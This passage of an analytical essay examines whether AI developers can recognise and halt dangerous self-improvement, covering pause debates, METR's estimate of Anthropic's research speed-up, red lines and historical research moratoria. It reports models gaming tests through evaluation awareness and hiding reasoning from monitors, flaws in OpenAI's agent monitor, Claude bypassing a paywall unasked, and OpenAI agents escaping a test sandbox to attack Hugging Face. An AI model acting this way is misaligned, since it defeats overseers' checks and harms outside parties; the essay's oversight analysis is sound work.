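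The people who want a stop disagree about whether a company should stop before its rivals do. Häggström wants a company to stop even if its rivals carry on. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waiting period unless competitors have to do the same. Supporters call the strategy of stopping alone SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has instead called for an international agreement to stop everyone.

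An international agreement requires governments to verify that nobody is cheating, and a company that stops alone may leave the field to a more reckless rival. Stopping could partly offset that risk by alerting governments to the danger. If a leading company gave up its business because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments would have better reason to believe it than if it issued another warning, and they might then restrain the rival too. But nobody knows how likely that is, and the company could probably do this only once.

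Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country and company. Such a pause would remove fear of authoritarian states as a reason to continue. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no, because of the benefits of AI and because he believes developers can build it safely.

### The case for carrying on

Those benefits are also the most direct argument against slowing down. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

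That is an enormous loss, but a catastrophe could kill about 8 billion people. A year's delay would save as many lives as were lost to it if it reduced the chance of extinction by only 0.075 percentage points. People who accept these figures and still oppose any delay must therefore think that delay would do almost nothing for safety or would make matters worse.

The waiting period could make matters worse by letting China take the lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in the November essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers didn't wait as well. Amodei would slow them down by restricting exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei's estimate. Chinese companies might also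 slow down somewhat on their own, to the extent that they learn from American models. The worry is still reasonable, especially if the agency extended the waiting period several times.

Others think that companies can decide for themselves when to delay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies know their own models best, and a common rule may delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one. But when one company delays alone, its competitors can keep going, so this approach does nothing to reduce competitive pressure.

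Trump opposes broad restrictions but not every kind of oversight. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The disagreement is mainly over whether the government should be able to force a company to slow down.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. In his view, the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. They might use that power to favour one company or to get hold of a dangerous model for the government. This objection applies more to letting officials block training or extend the waiting period than to the waiting period itself, because a fixed number of days leaves them little discretion.

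Le Pogam also suspects that the leading companies want to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company relatively more, although Amodei would apply them only at or near the frontier. The waiting period might have the opposite effect. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, the leader has to wait while a company just behind it can use its new model immediately.

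Google continued to release frontier models, putting out four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### Where the disagreements lie

In August, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* traced much of the dispute to different expectations of how fast AI will advance. People who expect the gains from self-improvement to diminish soon see little reason to accept a delay, while those who expect each generation to improve far more than the last will find 14 days absurdly short.

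But Amodei and Häggström both expect rapid and dangerous progress. They disagree about whether pacing would give researchers enough time to make each generation safer, and about whether a company should stop if its rivals won't. The first question is partly empirical. Amodei's position would become more plausible if alignment methods that worked on one generation kept working on the next, while repeated unpleasant surprises would favour Häggström's.

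Le Pogam is worried about the people in charge, so better alignment results wouldn't settle the argument with him. He and Amodei could agree about how dangerous a model was and still disagree about whether officials or its developer should decide what to do with it. Amodei would let officials overrule the developer, but he also promises that Anthropic would stop on its own if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That promise would help only if the company changed its mind while it could still stop the AI.

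## Can developers tell when the process should be halted?

A developer without a theory of Friendliness might still notice that its AI was improving itself dangerously fast, or that a new model was behaving badly. Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed of improvement, and METR's assessment in the autumn of 2026 is outsiders' best evidence of how close the company is to it. Judging a model's behaviour is harder, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

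### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the version in force since July sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

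Crossing this threshold would not necessarily lead to a halt. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic plans, by then, to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. The company could recognise the threshold in good time and continue with these safeguards in place.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would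 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this judgment on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If the rate of progress had doubled by 15 July, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in more than seven months.

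That same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already met it.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Its staff did not ask to try the unreleased models.

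Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most newspapers reported the result as CNA did in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

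METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

An outsider can miss an acceleration that the developer's own staff can see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's speed-up figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's figure includes the newest unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

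METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

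That share could determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic would then have passed the threshold if it counts the whole acceleration, but not if it counts only AI's part. The result also depends on the baseline, which under the policy is the fastest sustained rate. METR thought Anthropic's growth might have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the rate METR used, a speed-up of 1.9 times becomes about 1.6.

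### How firm the number is

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on where the analyst places the break in the trend. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by hugobowne give Anthropic's calculations for Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the later slope was 4.28 times the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5 it was 1.86 times, and at Sonnet 4.5 exactly 2 times. The slope of a line through only two or three recent models can change a lot when one score changes, and moving the break by one model could determine whether a company crosses a twofold threshold.

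METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

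Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. Another well-known METR measure is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people take. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. If the length doubles every four months, as one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues assumed, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

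With uncertainty this large, a developer must also decide how sure it needs to be before it acts. If its interval is as wide as METR's in proportion to the estimate, a company that wants to be confident it has passed 2 will wait until the estimate reaches about 2.5. A company that acts as soon as it can no longer rule out 2 will do so at about 1.4. The two companies could act many months apart even if both honestly reported the same data.

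In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were low. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of a model, but METR thought the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions made the answers poor evidence of the overall level of risk.

METR had much better access in the November assessment, with some restrictions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

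Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but withholding the details leaves the best evidence on when to halt with the company that would have to halt. McCandlish promised a further report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

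### What twofold progress implies about researchers

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the poll results very weak evidence.

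*AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) describes a trial in which METR gave experienced programmers 245 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026, but the trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

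METR later tried to repeat the measurement but could not get a reliable answer. METR (2026) explained in February that many more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still agreed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the results would understate its effect. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

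Developers can also use code output to estimate how much AI speeds up research. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. The models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

Each researcher can become much more productive while the company as a whole gains much less. Cotra treats capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the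 square root of researchers' output, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the output.

The same calculation for the range that METR considered plausible gives very different answers:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in researchers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

These figures assume that AI caused the whole speed-up. Cotra allows for other causes and for software accounting for a larger share of past growth, and gets 4 to 9 for a doubling. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Her estimate is close to what the staff reported, but both are uncertain and could be wrong.

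### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

A doubled rate of progress could be a new steady pace or the start of much faster progress, depending on whether AI's help grows more quickly than research gets harder. Suppose that after each doubling of capability, the next one takes 1.5 times as much research. If the better AI also doubles the research done per month, the next doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If the better AI increases monthly research by only 20%, the next doubling takes 25% longer, and progress slows even though AI is still helping.

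METR saw no evidence that a lack of ideas, data or computing power would seriously slow Anthropic over the following 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Cotra thought that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The public can do little to check either judgment. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw them were unsure how to fit the evidence together. This uncertainty is awkward for a developer that plans to halt when the loop becomes self-sustaining, because the developer may be able to see that progress has accelerated without knowing whether the acceleration will continue.

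### Judging whether a model is safe to use

Even a perfect measure of speed would not show whether a particular model could be trusted to work on its successor, and staff have to decide that before they start using the model internally.

Developers usually look for warning signs by putting the model in situations where it could cheat, deceive or sabotage and observing what it does. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens this evidence. Test scenarios often look artificial, and more capable models are generally better at spotting the signs. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, developers can't tell from that behaviour alone whether it would act the same way elsewhere.

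Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage their research. A safe model passes their tests 99% of the time, and an unsafe model that can't recognise the tests passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2%. But if an unsafe model recognises most of the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, so the developers learn almost nothing from it.

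Written reasoning can help developers judge a model's behavior, since many models work through a problem in words before they answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rose further when OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

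This evidence becomes less reliable if models write down less of what determines their answers. A model may reach a decision without writing down its real reasons. If developers penalise it for suspicious reasoning during training, it may learn to leave out the reasoning but keep the behaviour. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues saw the loss of readable reasoning as a milestone on the way to losing all understanding of how models work. Pachocki seems to have a similar concern, proposing that developers find a replacement for today's reasoning monitors before passing a capability limit.

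Developers also learn little about rare failures from tests. If a model behaves well in 100,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 100,000. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents took 100 risky actions a day, a failure rate at that limit would still produce 90 failures a day.

Developers therefore also need to catch bad behaviour in ordinary use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected production, but METR had not verified this. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall to obtain vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. The data contained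 no individual voter records. Cases like this alert developers to bad behaviour without a test to provoke it, but they don't show how many other cases went unnoticed.

A developer can still have good grounds for thinking a model is safe for now. If AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, as METR found in the autumn, people still have chances to catch its mistakes. This argument depends on what the model can't do, so it weakens with each generation, and a developer relying on it needs to know when it no longer holds.

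### What researchers thought about red lines

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether anyone could set a useful red line in advance. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses it. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from the wider industry and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI would speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and what could reduce the risks.

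Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems, including that a precise limit may miss the danger. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion that people worry about. Anthropic's threshold has this weakness because nothing in particular happens at a factor of 2. A speed-up of 3 might be manageable if people understand the models, but even 1.5 could be dangerous if nobody does.

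Enforcing red lines was another problem. One frontier researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others feared it would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried about timing, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would achieve nothing. Someone at a frontier company thought AI might soon reach any threshold people now chose, and that the threshold might turn out not to matter much. A former frontier researcher viewed red lines more favorably, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

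Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Their suggestions included requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, and giving outsiders more information about what companies use internally. METR's assessment was a voluntary version of this kind of disclosure, and it shows how much a company can hold back when it controls the redactions.

The sample was small and not random, and ten of the participants came through professional contacts or recommendations. Only one author identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. One participant had suggested watching for the point at which AI made researchers ten times as productive. Cotra and Anthropic's staff both estimated that the company had roughly reached that point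 by October 2026, but people were still arguing about what it meant.

### Which measurements would help most

The participant who proposed the tenfold milestone also wanted someone to measure AI's effect directly at frontier companies. A good test would give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group improves the next model with the same computing power. Staff might object less than the programmers in METR's trial did, because nobody would have to work without AI.

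Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could serve as a rough version of this experiment, since the company could compare researchers' progress before and after they get the newest model. Two weeks is probably too short to separate the effect from chance, but the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed might be long enough. Repeating the comparison over several model generations would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than research was getting harder, which a single figure for acceleration can't do.

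Outsiders have to rely on cruder signs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Before METR published its assessment, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. None of these signs is specific to self-improvement. A company's revenue, for example, could rise because it had taken customers from a rival.

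The most useful number for safety would be how often a developer's checks catch a model that someone has deliberately made unsafe. Auditors would receive a mix of normal and altered models without knowing which were which. If they missed three in ten altered models, a clean result would be weak grounds for letting a new model work on its successor. A high detection rate would be more reassuring, though a fault that arose by itself in training might be harder to find than one people had planted.

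## Earlier cases of scientists facing a process they did not fully understand

If Yudkowsky's claim holds for human designers in general, scientists in other fields should rarely have halted work that they didn't fully understand. The physicists who built the atomic bomb seem to fit the claim, since they carried on after one of them suggested that it might set fire to the atmosphere. But biologists or their funders have since halted research at least three times over dangers that nobody could fully assess.

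### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists planning the bomb at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would be hotter than anything people had ever produced on Earth. It might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that if this were possible, a single secret test by either the Americans or the Germans could have destroyed the world.

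Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe did a calculation and found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react, as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe thought this had quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

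Emil Konopinski later studied the problem more thoroughly, and in 1946, a year after the first test, he wrote a report on it with Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion would produce in very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost / energy produced

Fusion can spread only if this factor falls below 1. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it reached that minimum only above 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. By their figures, this would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. They still called further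 work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Nobody stopped the project during these calculations. The danger would arise only when a bomb exploded, so the physicists had three years to check while their colleagues built the bomb. Developers of a self-improving AI may not be able to keep building safely while they check, because using the AI to build its successor may itself be dangerous.

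In a well-known story, Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in a 1959 magazine article. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball doubts how much of her interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number is also uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

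Bethe said there had never been any chance of atmospheric ignition, which he called "simply impossible". He had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In an old article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020, he argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be even rarer than the very slow reactions inside stars. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations Bethe had made. Compton, who had some power to stop the project, therefore understood the danger less well than the theorists did.

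A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord illustrates this with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954, which exploded with three times the force that Los Alamos scientists had predicted because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. They had spent longer on that prediction than on the question of the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then. Suppose that a calculation puts a risk at three in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then

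0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013

or about 13 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible mistake.

Ord also thinks the physicists checked their work in poor conditions. Secrecy prevented outside review, and they had reason to hope for a reassuring answer because their country wanted the bomb. He suggests that a "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding, and a second group of physicists could have studied the problem independently.

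The physicists hurried mainly because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Ord considers this reasonable given what they knew, although the German programme never came close and sped up slightly because of signs of the American one. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the American project continued while the war with Japan went on. The Germans also worried about a chain reaction that wouldn't stop. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had given him no clear answer about this, and that Hitler was not pleased. But according to Nautilus, the German project faltered because its scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time.

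This case only weakly supports the old claim. The physicists understood enough that they almost immediately saw a reason to stop, and they carried on because they thought they had ruled it out.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species and copy them inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to do this with DNA from a tumour virus. Two years later, despite his decision, other scientists were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, to do the same kind of experiment. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes Berg as saying he was "really shocked".

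Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that they didn't already make. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They worried because the bacterium they used, *E. coli*, commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

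They had very little evidence. They wrote that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile experiments. The halt was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, when people would have to discuss the halt again.

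According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone complied. There were no inspectors, so this can only mean that no violations are known. But a violation would probably have been noticed, because the field was small, its members shared materials, and scientists had to publish an experiment to get credit for it.

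About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments suspected to be more dangerous, and that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Containment let the scientists resume work while they still knew little about the hazards.

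### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Virologists do such gain-of-function research partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for. They understood how an altered virus could cause a pandemic if it escaped, but they disagreed about how likely an escape was and whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

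Influenza researchers had already paused some of this work themselves in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In the summer of 2014, accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories made the danger harder to dismiss. The government then asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily, and later allowed some of their projects to continue. It had no power over laboratories in other countries.

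The funding pause lasted a little over three years, until December 2017. Officials ended it once they had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals individually, although virologists still disagreed about the size of the risk. A funder could wait more easily than the virologists, whose careers depended on the experiments.

### Mirror bacteria, 2024

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

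In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making such bacteria. The group thought the first one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make it and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. It said work on single mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, could continue.

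These scientists inferred the danger from what biologists know about immunity, but they couldn't test it without making a mirror bacterium. They also couldn't stop other laboratories from making one, but few had the skills to compete with them, and none was close to having one to sell.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Mirror bacteria |
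|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A wartime enemy | Laboratories hoping to publish first | Laboratories hoping to publish first, some of them abroad | A few laboratories |
| Detecting a breach | Very hard | Fairly easy in a small, open field | Easy for federal grants, hard elsewhere | Fairly easy while few people have the skills |
| Gain forgone by halting | A weapon that might decide the war | Some months of research | Some knowledge about future pandemics | Small, since chemists can make mirror molecules without bacteria |
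| Understanding of the danger | Good theory, little experiment | Suspicion | Known mechanism, disputed odds | Mechanism inferred but untested |
| Length of the halt | None | 7 months | 38 months | No end date |

Two explanations fit this table equally well. The only case without a halt is the one with a powerful rival, which supports the competition view, but it is also the only case in which the scientists thought they had ruled out the danger. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which scientists faced a strong rival and couldn't settle whether the danger was real. None of the four cases meets both conditions, though an AI company in 2026 may well be in that position.

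The old claim is a poor general rule about designers. The biologists of 1974 had the least understanding of their danger, yet they stopped within months of discussing it and gave their ignorance as the reason. They could see that others were about to make molecules no one had studied, even without a theory of which molecules were harmful.

Yudkowsky could reply that these scientists stopped before they had anything to shut down. Berg and colleagues deferred experiments that nobody had started, and the mirror-life researchers stopped a decade before they expected mirror life to be possible. The funding pause came closest to interrupting work in progress, but an outside body ordered it. A virus or a plasmid also can't pass a safety test by behaving well only when it is watched. We can therefore learn little from these cases about whether designers would halt a system that is already improving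 and looks safe.

The biologists also had ways to resume their work that an AI developer may lack. They could use a weakened bacterium that would die outside the laboratory and still learn what they wanted. A developer who weakened a model in a similar way would probably lose the abilities that made it useful for AI research.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Four cases are a small sample, and historians have found many others in which people gave up a promising technology. Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb that was never built. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is because they remember the weapons that were built and assume the abandoned ones would never have worked.

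He may be right about the number, but many of his examples have little to do with danger. Some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and he finds only a few in which treaties, public opinion or worries about risk seem to have been decisive. Those few still show that a feasible technology can remain unbuilt.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, collecting cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and estimates its value by mid-century at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. So people sometimes forgo enormous gains, though much of this value would be climate damage avoided worldwide, which no company could collect as profit. The project's definition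 excludes a developer who halts for fear of being killed by its own AI, since that would be self-interest.

All these collections include only the cases that people recorded. A laboratory may have left no record if it quietly dropped a dangerous idea, or if it ignored a danger and was lucky. If scientists had ever carried on and destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to record it. The share of known cases that ended in restraint is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an AI company would halt.

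Maas is cautious about AI. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or missing for AI. A company can sell each model on the way to a more dangerous one, and several companies are doing so.

None of the three biological halts required a company to give up a product it was already selling. Herbert Boyer had no biotechnology company to protect when he signed the 1974 letter. He co-founded Genentech in 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference let most of the research resume.

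## What AI companies did in 2026 when they saw cause to halt

None of the scientists in those earlier cases faced a strong rival and an uncertain danger while selling a product. OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position in 2026, and both stopped work on frontier models several times. Most of these halts lasted days or weeks and stopped only part of the work, so how they bear on the old claim depends on what each company stopped and why.

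### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was putting agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym when some of them escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Exame reports that METR found about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The attack had been over for a week by then, so the company could only halt its other work.

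OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Agents that do AI research have to execute code, so the halt presumably interrupted some of their work, though OpenAI did not publish how much.

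OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The largest RL run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

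OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments better and monitor more of them. Before the attack, it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause that activity, though not the whole programme. Staff can apply this rule without a theory of the model's goals, because being unable to rule out a breach is enough reason to pause.

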